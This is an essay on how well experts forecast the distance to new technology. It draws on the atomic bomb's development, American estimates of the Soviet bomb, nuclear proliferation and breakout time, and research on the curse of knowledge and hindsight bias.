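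Only the estimate of how much of the isotope a bomb needed had changed. A tonne is about 2,200 times as much as a pound, so anyone who had been thinking in tonnes could now imagine a plant thousands of times smaller. Nobody had built a new instrument or a better separating machine, and someone still had to separate the isotope and make a weapon from it. Bohr's objection had depended on the quantity, which neither he nor his colleagues in Princeton had worked out correctly.

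*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that the memorandum's analysis was sound but that its new estimate of the critical mass was "far too low". The real value is tens of kilograms, around a hundred times the estimate. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement of how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and they assumed that almost every collision would split a nucleus.

Errors of this kind have large effects on the estimated critical mass. The critical width grows in proportion to the distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, so the mass grows with the cube of that distance. If neutrons travel four times as far as someone assumes, the critical mass is 64 times as large as they calculate.

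The central conclusion survived the error because tens of kilograms is still much less than tons, and an aeroplane can carry it. The judgement about cost was less secure, because each bomb would need about a hundred times as much separated material as Frisch and Peierls had estimated. With the correct mass, they would have found it harder to write that the cost was certainly not prohibitive. Their mistake made the bomb look closer than it was and may have helped persuade people to start work on it.

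The British government set up the MAUD committee to examine the idea. Its report of July 1941 concluded that a uranium bomb was possible and would contain about 25 pounds of active material. The committee estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. This was the first detailed forecast by people who had identified every major requirement for a bomb.

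The American effort was still small. The Army and Navy had provided $6,000 in early 1940, after Einstein's letter. According to *Fermi and Szilard*, the Anglo-American project to build a bomb began late in 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant had alerted American colleagues to the memorandum. By then the calculation was more than a year and a half old. It had immediately made a bomb look nearer, but it brought an actual bomb closer only when it reached a country that could act on it.

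### From the reactor to the test

On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started and stopped the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Herbert Anderson, a member of the team, later wondered how Fermi came to build the chain reaction that Szilard had invented eight years earlier. In an interview excerpt published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard recalls shaking Fermi's hand and telling him this would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

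The experiment made it unlikely that some law of nature ruled out a bomb, as Badash and colleagues point out. It also made a second route to a bomb practicable. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton had suggested that a reactor would turn some of the common isotope of uranium into a new element that would also split easily. Neither Fermi nor Szilard had thought of this. The element, plutonium, differs chemically from uranium, so ordinary chemistry could separate the two. When Bohr judged in April 1939 that a bomb would take a whole country's effort to build, he had considered only the route through uranium-235. In a computer game's tech tree, plutonium would be an "or" link that bypassed separating isotopes.

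In 1942 there still wasn't enough of either material. The Manhattan Project built huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State to produce both. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people. The total cost of $2 billion was more than 300,000 times the original grant and about a hundred times MAUD's estimate for its plant. The comparison with MAUD's estimate isn't quite fair, because the Americans also paid for several methods at once, the design work and whole new towns.

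Teller later recalled that Bohr said, on seeing the project, that he had been right, because the Americans had turned the country into a factory. He was right in one sense, since "the entire efforts of a country" was a good estimate for a country the size of Denmark. But the project accounted for less than one percent of what the United States spent on the war, so the estimate was much too high for America.

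Badash and colleagues observe that nobody in 1939 could have predicted the bomb's final cost, and that history might have been different if someone had. Roosevelt agreed to a committee and a few thousand dollars, but an accurate estimate might well have convinced him that a bomb was out of reach during the war. People who underestimate the effort needed are more likely to begin, and a forecast can then come closer to the right date than its reasoning justifies.

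The test, called Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had bet on how powerful the explosion would be, with guesses ranging from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The explosion was equivalent to more than 20,000 tons. Even when the finished device stood on its tower, the people who had built it disagreed about whether it would detonate.

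In the spring of 1945, Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But to someone who didn't know nuclear physics, the idea that two small pieces of inert metal could destroy a city would be absurd.

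Leahy judged the bomb by its distance from ordinary explosives, which was the wrong starting point. His expertise made him more confident, but it concerned chemical reactions and was no help in judging this weapon. By 1945 physicists had measured the relevant nuclear reactions and had run reactors for more than two years, so he could have asked them.

### The German programme and Farm Hall

Germany started earlier than its enemies. On 22 April 1939 a French team published a paper in Nature reporting 3.5 neutrons per fission, somewhat above the true number. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an explosive. On 29 April another branch of the government held a conference and decided to collect all the uranium in the country. Badash and colleagues report that when war broke out in September, Germany was the only great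 power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

The German nuclear program never came close to a bomb. In early 1942 the German army decided that a weapon could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of most of the research. The work continued on a small scale, with Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, as its most prominent physicist. When the Allies arrived in 1945, the Germans still had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved more than two years earlier.

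The British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts, which the British government released in 1992, cover the evening of 6 August 1945, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it was a uranium bomb. He then said that a bomb would need about two tons of uranium-235, and Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms.

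Heisenberg explained his large figure by starting from the 80 rounds of doubling. He reasoned that a neutron and its descendants wander at random through the metal for 80 steps, and that the sphere has to be large enough to contain the whole walk. After 80 random steps a particle is typically about nine step-lengths (the square root of 80) from where it started, so the sphere would be large and very heavy. But a chain reaction can lose many of its neutrons at every step, provided that each fission still causes more than one other. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture with a better method and a far smaller result.

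Historians disagree about what Heisenberg knew during the war. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg understood how small a bomb could be and kept this from the authorities. Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms and the speed with which Heisenberg found the right method both support Powers. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who annotated the transcripts, and the historian Paul Lawrence Rose concluded that Heisenberg had never done the calculation properly. He gave the wrong argument to close colleagues in private, when he had no obvious reason to deceive them, and he would hardly have needed a week to find the solution if he had solved the problem years earlier.

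The second interpretation explains the evening of 6 August better, but it doesn't explain the 50 kilograms. He might have heard or guessed that figure without deriving it. A February 1942 report for the German army had put the amount at 10 to 100 kilograms without giving a derivation.

That report also makes the dispute about Heisenberg less important for judging distance. MAUD's figure of 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms, is within the German range. With similar estimates of the material needed, the British committee recommended going ahead and the German army largely withdrew. They differed in what they expected of the war and of their industry. Whatever Heisenberg had calculated, he regarded the remaining effort as the obstacle. He said at Farm Hall that in 1942 the German scientists would not have had the courage to ask their government for 120,000 workers.

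### A short step or a national effort

The judgements made over these twelve years didn't become steadily more hopeful as the bomb came closer:

| Date | Judgement | Main thing missing | Years until Trinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford: moonshine, with present means | The discovery of fission | 11.8 |
| January 1936 | Bohr: the goal is getting more remote | The discovery of fission | 9.5 |
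| Early 1939 | Fermi: a ten percent chance of a chain reaction | Evidence of neutrons from fission | 6.5 |
| April 1939 | Bohr: the entire efforts of a country | Separated material | 6.3 |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls: difficulties not insuperable | Separated material | 5.3 |
| July 1941 | MAUD: material by the end of 1943 | Separated material | 4.0 |
| Spring 1945 | Leahy: it will never go off | A test | 0.3 |

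On one reading of this history, the bomb was a short step from what laboratories could already do in the 1930s. Fermi's group produced fission in 1934 with modest equipment, and the experiment that detected the neutrons from fission took an afternoon. If Weizmann had raised £2,000, Szilard's survey of the elements might have reached uranium several years before Hahn did. Within days of the French paper of April 1939, German and British scientists had independently approached their governments, and Soviet physicists were discussing a bomb.

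On the other reading, the bomb was close only for a state that could spend $2 billion on it. Britain had the crucial calculation first but moved its work to North America. Germany had an early start and excellent chemists but didn't get as far as a working reactor. By this account, an analyst who concluded from a university laboratory in 1939 that a bomb was a few steps away was overlooking nearly all the work. Once the Americans had shown that a bomb could be built, intelligence agencies soon had to answer the separate question of how long other countries would need.

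The two readings apply to different periods. Until 1939 the missing item was a discovery that required little money, and no one could have predicted its date because it depended on somebody interpreting a familiar experiment correctly. From 1940 the missing items were mostly known and expensive. The MAUD committee expected to need about two and a half years and the Americans took four, a moderate error for a project unlike any attempted before. A list of prerequisites was therefore nearly useless for forecasting in 1933 but quite useful in 1941, when the list was almost complete and a government was about to pay for everything on it.

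The war makes it hard to say when the bomb would have arrived if fission had been discovered at another time. If someone had recognized fission in 1934, no major power would have been fighting for its survival, and perhaps nobody would have paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford. The bomb might have arrived in 1940 or in 1955. The actual date depended as much on the accident that fission was discovered nine months before the war as on the difficulty of the work.

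This one case refutes some general rules. It shows that a leading expert can call a technology moonshine less than twelve years before it exists, and that a calculation that is wrong by a factor of a hundred can help bring it closer. But people remember Rutherford's remark because it proved wrong, as with the failed claims of impossibility on Ćirković's list. In 1934 Rutherford, Oliphant and Harteck also produced nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the laboratory. That was more than four years before anyone recognized fission, but no power station runs on fusion yet.

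## Estimates of when other countries would get the bomb

From July 1945 American officials knew that a bomb was possible, what it required and how long it had taken them, but they still had to judge how long another country would need. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, considers this an unusually simple forecasting problem, because it concerned one rival and one technology whose details the forecasters knew. Yet their estimates ranged from two years to never. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the news surprised even people whose estimates had been nearly right.

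### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944 about control of the bomb after the war. They thought the Soviets could develop one in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites historians who believe that the two men wanted to dispel President Roosevelt's hope of a lasting Anglo-American monopoly, which would have given them a reason to stress a short period.

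When Stimson briefed President Truman the following April, he expected the American lead to last "some years" but not indefinitely, since scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). In June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration of a bomb to overcome the head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

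General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to take twenty years. The CIA's forecasts fell between these extremes. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from 1946 to 1949. The table counts each forecast from the date it was made, unless the forecaster chose another starting point.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
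| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Three or four years | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | Twenty years | 16 years too late |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Three or four years after the first demonstration | Up to a year too early |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | Perhaps six years | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets work in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too late |
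| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Five years | About 2 years too late |
| October 1946 | CIA | Between 1950 and 1953 | Up to 4 years too late |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least four years | At least 2½ years too late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 4 years too late |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same as in July 1948 | 4 years too late |

The CIA issued the last of these forecasts five days before the test. Steury observes that the agency's estimates became more precise but less accurate as analysts revised them. The first gave a range of dates, and in later revisions the analysts favoured the later dates in that range.

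Some of the errors depend on when the count begins. If Bush and Conant meant three or four years from the first use of the bomb, their forecast was as good as the Chicago committee's. Gordin finds that the end point was also vague, since "having a bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, testing one or owning a stockpile. So people could repeat "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the forecast date kept moving. The repetition was also reassuring, because forecasters who gave the same number seemed to agree even when their reasons conflicted.

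### Why Groves expected a long wait

In September 1945 Groves told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need three years for the science and, with a major effort, five for the industrial problems. The passage Gordin quotes from the meeting notes doesn't specify whether these periods overlap. The estimate implies a Soviet bomb in 1950 if they do, and in 1953 if one follows the other. Groves also mentioned seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. Within two months he told the Senate that 20 years was more likely than 15.

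He had asked American manufacturers for their opinion. The historian Vince Houghton describes their answers in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. An official of DuPont, the company that built the plutonium plant at Hanford, said that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant pound itself to pieces. He didn't think the Soviets would live long enough to copy Hanford, even from complete blueprints. On 1 June 1945 four senior executives gave their views to the committee advising on atomic policy:

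- Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, thought that a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that a plant for separating uranium magnetically would take at least three years to reach full operation, with help from captured German scientists.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a plant that separated uranium as a gas, half of it for developing the barriers through which the gas passes.
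- James White of Tennessee Eastman gave no number but doubted that the Soviets could make sufficiently precise equipment.

The Americans had built all of these plants, but a country needs only one route to the material to build a bomb. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Rafferty's ten-year estimate did not apply to it. Carpenter's estimate of four or five years, counted from the day he spoke, gave a date of 1949 or 1950. Groves thus had an almost correct estimate for plutonium from the company that knew the most about producing it.

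Instead, the testimony made him more confident in his own figure. In a June 1948 magazine article, he wrote that the Soviets couldn't have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. He added that the drawings for the Oak Ridge plants would weigh more than 230 tons. That weight reflects the effort that went into several parallel American plants and doesn't show how long a country would need to build one. Houghton calls the mistake "mirror-imaging", assuming that a rival will do things the same way as oneself.

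Groves also had a reason he couldn't give in public. According to Gordin, he controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American purchasing body. On this view, uranium was the prerequisite that would hold the Soviets back, however skilled their physicists and engineers were, and Groves could keep it from them.

The weak point was relying on known uranium deposits. Before the war, people used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few prospectors had looked for it. In June 1945, Franck and his colleagues on the Chicago committee had recognized that nobody had searched properly, though they didn't know where the ore was. They pointed out that the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, and that the chance of its having no large deposits was too small to rely on.

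### How the CIA counted from ore to bombs

The CIA's analysts could learn little about Soviet research directly, because Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war and the security police ran the weapons plants. Steury reports that many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. They estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb from what they thought they could measure, above all its supply of uranium, using the American project as a guide.

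In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a very small reactor, comparable with Fermi's of December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from Fermi's reactor to their first test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit", but the first Soviet test came earlier.

Steury concludes that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviet project. For this stretch of the work, however, the timetable was accurate, and the analysts just started it too late. The first Soviet reactor began operating in December 1946, and adding 31 months gives the summer of 1949. One match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the analysts' larger mistake was about what the Soviets already had.

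The analysts had received good evidence on that question. From late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium to ship to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal. A source at the plant later supplied shipping papers that listed a known uranium works near Moscow as the destination, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

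Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets might be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, the uranium the CIA believed they had would run out in less than four years. The two estimates conflicted, so at least one was probably wrong. The analysts trusted the estimate of reserves, which came from prewar geological surveys, and decided that the Soviet programme must be in difficulty.

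By July 1948 US analysts had raised their estimate of Soviet uranium ore. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* mentions the new information, along with a report that slow progress had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. But the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb remained mid-1953. After the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that the agency had based its estimates of Soviet ore entirely on geological reasoning.

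Because American leaders expected a long wait, they also put less effort into checking whether it would be long. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, argues that they thought they had years or even decades to rebuild the intelligence organization that had tracked the German bomb programme. Many of the resulting estimates relied only on American and German experience and used no information from the Soviet Union. Because these estimates indicated no immediate danger, leaders felt no pressure to collect better information.

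### New ore, stolen plans and a proof that it works

Soviet geologists searched the country for uranium after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were so remote that roads and other facilities would take years to build. By 1946 the Soviets were also working deposits in the Urals. Much of their ore contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the best ore that the Americans controlled. Groves was right that this would slow them down, as Gordin acknowledges. But a government can use poor ore instead of rich ore if it is willing to mine and process far more of it.

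Joseph Stalin was willing and able to take labour and materials from an impoverished population and to seize factories in Central and Eastern Europe. Groves had estimated what the ruined Soviet economy could spare for a bomb under normal conditions. One of his estimates allowed for a "major effort", but he underestimated how much such an effort could achieve.

The Soviets also had sources inside the Manhattan Project. Gordin finds no forecast that explicitly accounted for this, although Groves knew more than most people about the spying. According to Steury, CIA analysts believed as late as 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spying. Carpenter's estimate had assumed that the Soviets would start with basic plans, which made it more realistic than he could have known.

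The Soviets also had capable physicists. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a team from the research organization RAND later examined Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and concluded that nuclear physics there had been as advanced as anywhere. Without espionage, the Soviets could probably have found the same answers later. It is hard to separate the time espionage saved them from the time saved by the official American history of the project, published in 1945, and by the German specialists who worked in the Soviet Union.

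After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb could work. Steury calls this knowledge an "incalculable advantage". In June 1945, one argument Franck and colleagues made against a surprise atomic attack on Japan was that it would give other countries this knowledge. They wanted other countries to enter an arms race reluctantly and on guesswork, without definite knowledge that the "thing does work".

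Knowing that a bomb is possible doesn't remove the work of mining ore and building reactors. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima to its first test, slightly longer than the three and a half years Gordin gives for the Manhattan Project, and he adds that no country since has been faster than the Americans. The knowledge helps mainly with the decision to start. Roosevelt had to risk $2 billion on something that might be impossible, while Stalin risked only that his own engineers would fail. Engineers who know a bomb can be built can also treat an unexpected failure as a mistake to correct rather than a reason to give up.

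### The Nth Country Experiment

Physicists and engineers had disagreed about what the "secret" of the bomb was. In Gordin's account, physicists thought it was the physics, which was not especially difficult, while Groves thought it was the industry needed to build it. In 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, which tested the physicists' part of the problem. The "Nth" country was the unknown next one that might want a bomb.

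The laboratory asked whether a few competent people without secret information could produce a credible design for a nuclear explosive. It gave the task to two young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. A third later replaced one of them. They could use only unclassified publications. Whenever they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. By the time the project ended in 1967, they had a detailed design that the laboratory judged credible.

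The result is strong evidence that a lack of secret design knowledge would not stop a determined country for long. It gives no estimate of the time to an actual weapon, because the experiment assumed that the country already had the nuclear material, the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project. Nobody built or tested the device, and a real team would have had to run the experiments whose results Livermore's staff supplied on paper.

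The participants also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published nuclear research, advantages that Fermi and Szilard lacked in 1939. The experiment therefore shows how close a well-educated physicist in the 1960s was to being able to design a bomb. A country with two such physicists but no uranium would still have been far from building one, even if it was close to having a design.

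### Countries that could have built one

In 1946 the physicists Bethe and Seitz estimated how long it would take other countries to make nuclear weapons. According to Gordin, they concluded that it would take five years, and the countries they discussed included the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland. The Soviet Union took about three years. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, while Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never built one. Five years may have been a reasonable estimate of how long several of these countries would need if they tried, but as a forecast of when they would have the bomb, it would have been wrong for all of them except the Soviet Union.

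President Kennedy gave the best-known warning of this kind in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. He said he saw a possibility of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

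In 2009, Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of such forecasts for the Brookings Institution and found that they had generally exaggerated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Early forecasters looked mainly for countries with the necessary science and industry, so they worried about advanced states such as Sweden, West Germany and Japan. Technical ability is easier to observe than intention, because reactors and physics departments are visible, while a government's plans may be secret or not yet made.

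Suppose that 20 countries could each build a bomb within ten years, and that each has a 10 percent chance of deciding to do so. The expected number of new nuclear powers is two, but an analyst who counts capable countries would predict 20. A better estimate of the technical distance would hardly improve the forecast, because nearly all the uncertainty is about whether each country will decide to build a bomb. Governments may decide against it because an ally protects them, because their neighbours would build bombs too, or because they would lose trade and foreign help with nuclear power.

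Kennedy, however, spoke of a possibility, which is the weak conclusion, and he wanted to prevent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been without these efforts, so the difference between 25 and nine doesn't measure how bad the original judgement was.

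### Nuclear latency and breakout time

A country has nuclear latency if it has the technical means to build nuclear weapons but hasn't built them. Researchers often use plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium as a visible sign of latency. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of such plants in 2015. It covers facilities in some thirty countries from 1939 to 2012, from laboratory installations to full-sized factories.

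Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so roughly one in three of those with such a plant went on to build a bomb. This proportion mixes the effect of having the means to build a bomb with the effect of wanting one, so it isn't the chance that a country acquiring a plant will build weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union built their first plants because they had already decided to make a bomb, whereas Japan and the Netherlands developed theirs for nuclear power. The proportion also counts a small laboratory the same as a large factory, although they leave a country at very different distances from a bomb.

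"Breakout time" is a narrower measure, usually meaning the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. The simplest calculation divides the remaining separation work by the amount the country's centrifuges can do each week. If one bomb's worth of material needs 100 units of work and the plant does two units a week, breakout takes 50 weeks. If the country already has partly enriched uranium that took 90 of those units to produce, breakout takes five weeks. Twice as many centrifuges would halve either figure.

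Before the nuclear agreement of 2015, American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that this would take at least a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then installed better centrifuges and enriched uranium to much higher levels. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the time at one or two weeks.

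Breakout time is counted from when Iran's leaders decide to proceed, so Iran could have remained a week or two from breakout for many years without coming any closer to a bomb. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Breakout time also leaves out the work that follows enrichment. General Mark Milley, then America's highest-ranking officer, told Congress in March 2023 that making a weapon would take several more months. Putting it on a missile could take longer.

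The calculation also assumes that nobody interferes. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and afterwards international inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. Outsiders didn't know how much of the stock Iran could recover or how many centrifuges still worked, so both inputs to the calculation became uncertain. An estimate in days had been possible only because inspectors had been counting the material and machines.

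### Which errors point which way

Forecasters placed the Soviet bomb too far in the future because they underestimated what the Soviets had and could obtain. They assumed that the known ore was all there was and that American methods were the only ones. They also discounted stolen information and judged Soviet industry by what it could do in ordinary times. Later forecasts placed countries too close to a bomb because analysts focused on whether those countries could build one and paid too little attention to whether they wanted to. Breakout time can also make a bomb seem too close, since people may mistake the time needed for one stage for the time needed to finish a weapon.

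These errors can offset each other. The physicists who expected a Soviet bomb in about five years came closer than Groves, but Gordin doesn't think their reasoning was much better. They gave too little weight to industry, which was the main obstacle, but Stalin's willingness to sacrifice almost anything for the bomb shortened the delay. The same reasoning would give forecasts that were far too early for countries whose governments wanted the bomb less, as it did for Sweden and Switzerland.

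## How well people who have a skill judge the distance for those who lack it

The United States already had the atomic bomb when General Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build one. Groves was an advanced observer, someone who has a capability and judges how far others are from it. Such observers know what the work involves, so people tend to trust their estimates. But their own experience can mislead them about how the work will go for people with other tools and less knowledge.

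### Four sources of error

An advanced observer can go wrong in at least four ways:

- Levels far below his own look alike to him, as the bow and the bomb might to Klurl, so the distance between them seems too small.
- He forgets prerequisites that have become second nature. A chemist who lists what a beginner needs may not think of mentioning clean glassware. His list is too short, and the distance again seems too small.
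- He assumes that others must use his methods, as Trapaucius did with exact mental arithmetic, and treats the lack of them as fatal. If the builders can do without those methods, the distance seems too large.
- He misjudges how fast the others work. He may credit them with his own speed, or he may watch one slow worker and overlook the thousands who could share the job, so this error can go either way.

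Suppose the true distance is 100 years. An observer who forgets half of the work will estimate 50. If he also has in mind a route three times as long as necessary, he will estimate 150. If he then misjudges the builders' speed by a factor of four, his estimate could be as low as about 38 years or as high as 600. Because the errors run in both directions, no single multiplier corrects every estimate, as doubling would if observers only ever forgot half of the work. Correcting an estimate requires knowing which errors the observer made, and he usually doesn't know that himself.

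### Predicting how beginners will do

The best-known test of experts' predictions is a pair of studies that Pamela Hinds published in 1999. In one, experts, people with some experience and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task with a mobile phone, and Hinds compared the predictions with the actual times. The experts were salespeople, and mobile phones were still unfamiliar to many people. In the other, she varied people's expertise herself, so the results could not simply reflect the kind of person who becomes an expert.

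In both studies, people with more expertise were worse at predicting how long novices would need. They underestimated the time, and techniques designed to correct this did little to help them. People with an intermediate level of skill may be the best judges, since they know the task but still remember learning it. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes what appears to be the same study and puts the error at a factor of about two, but gets the direction wrong, reporting that the salespeople's estimates were too long.

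Elizabeth Newton found a much larger error in her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. She asked some participants to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half of them. Listeners recognized 3 out of 120, or 2.5 percent, so the tappers' prediction was too high by a factor of 20. Tappers can't help hearing the melody in their heads while they tap, but listeners hear only knocks. The tappers therefore overlook that the melody is a prerequisite for recognizing the song.

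Newton's task tests communication rather than learning, but it shows how an observer can leave an item off a list of requirements without noticing. *The Curse of Expertise* studied how well people think they can explain things. Participants were more confident about explaining subjects they knew well, but the gaps in their understanding surprised them when they had to write full explanations. Educated people misjudged themselves on topics related to their college major, though they were accurate on topics that were merely familiar. So until he tries, a specialist may feel sure that he could list everything a technology requires.

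### The curse of knowledge

Economists call the difficulty of setting aside what one knows the "curse of knowledge". Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether it persists when people have money at stake. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Two other groups of nine students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings included, and traded certificates that paid the first group's average prediction. To price the certificates correctly, the traders had to ignore the actual earnings.

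Camerer and his co-authors measured the bias with a number w:

estimate = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (the first group's prediction).

A w of 0 means no bias, and a w of 1 means the trader thinks everyone knew what he knows. If the first group predicted $3 a share and the company earned $4, a trader who values the certificate at $3.50 has a w of one half.

Prices settled between the two extremes. Another 32 students made the same estimates individually, without trading, and their bias was about twice as large. Thirteen of them learned the correct answer after every guess, but this didn't reduce their bias. Trading reduced the bias because the less biased traders were slightly more active, and people had a fair idea of how biased they were compared with others. In a separate 1996 study, Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell found that explicit warnings about the bias didn't reduce it either.

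The informed students' estimates consistently erred towards what they themselves knew. They were too high for companies that had earned more than the first group predicted, and too low for companies that had earned less. By analogy, an observer who knows an easy route to a technology will tend to assume that the builders will find it, and will expect the technology too soon, while one who knows only a hard route will tend to assume that the builders need it, and will expect the technology too late. This is an inference, because the experiment tested predictions of what other people believe, not of what they can build.

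### Why past steps look obvious

Advanced observers also judge with hindsight, because their own people have already taken the steps that the others still face. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975. In the first, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003), students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one.

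Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the chance students gave a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and in every one people found an outcome more likely after reading that it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

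Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Raising the estimate after learning an outcome isn't always a mistake, since the outcome can teach people about what caused it. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students, who had also read an outcome, to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe this as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event, and note that there are more than 800 papers on the subject.

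Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that about 73 percent of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't. They also repeated a 1977 experiment on judgments about scientific findings, with 608 people, and found an effect of 0.40. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists two failures. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) registered their plan in advance and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Given the larger literature, the effect is probably real, but it may be weaker or more dependent on the task than the 1975 results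 suggest.

Fischhoff's participants estimated probabilities rather than counting steps, but the change in what seemed relevant suggests how hindsight could shorten a count. Someone who knows that uranium nuclei split will notice Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion and see a direct path from the neutron to fission. He is less likely to remember the chemists who spent years identifying new elements that didn't exist. Without the dead ends, only the steps that worked remain, and each looks like the natural next one. An observer guided by that story will expect the builders to go straight from one successful step to another. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns more generally that people who find the past unsurprising will often be surprised by the future.

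### Language models and exam questions

Researchers can now test an advanced observer more directly by using language models, many of which can answer nearly all the questions in exams that students find difficult. Researchers can ask a model which questions students will get wrong and compare its predictions with the students' results.

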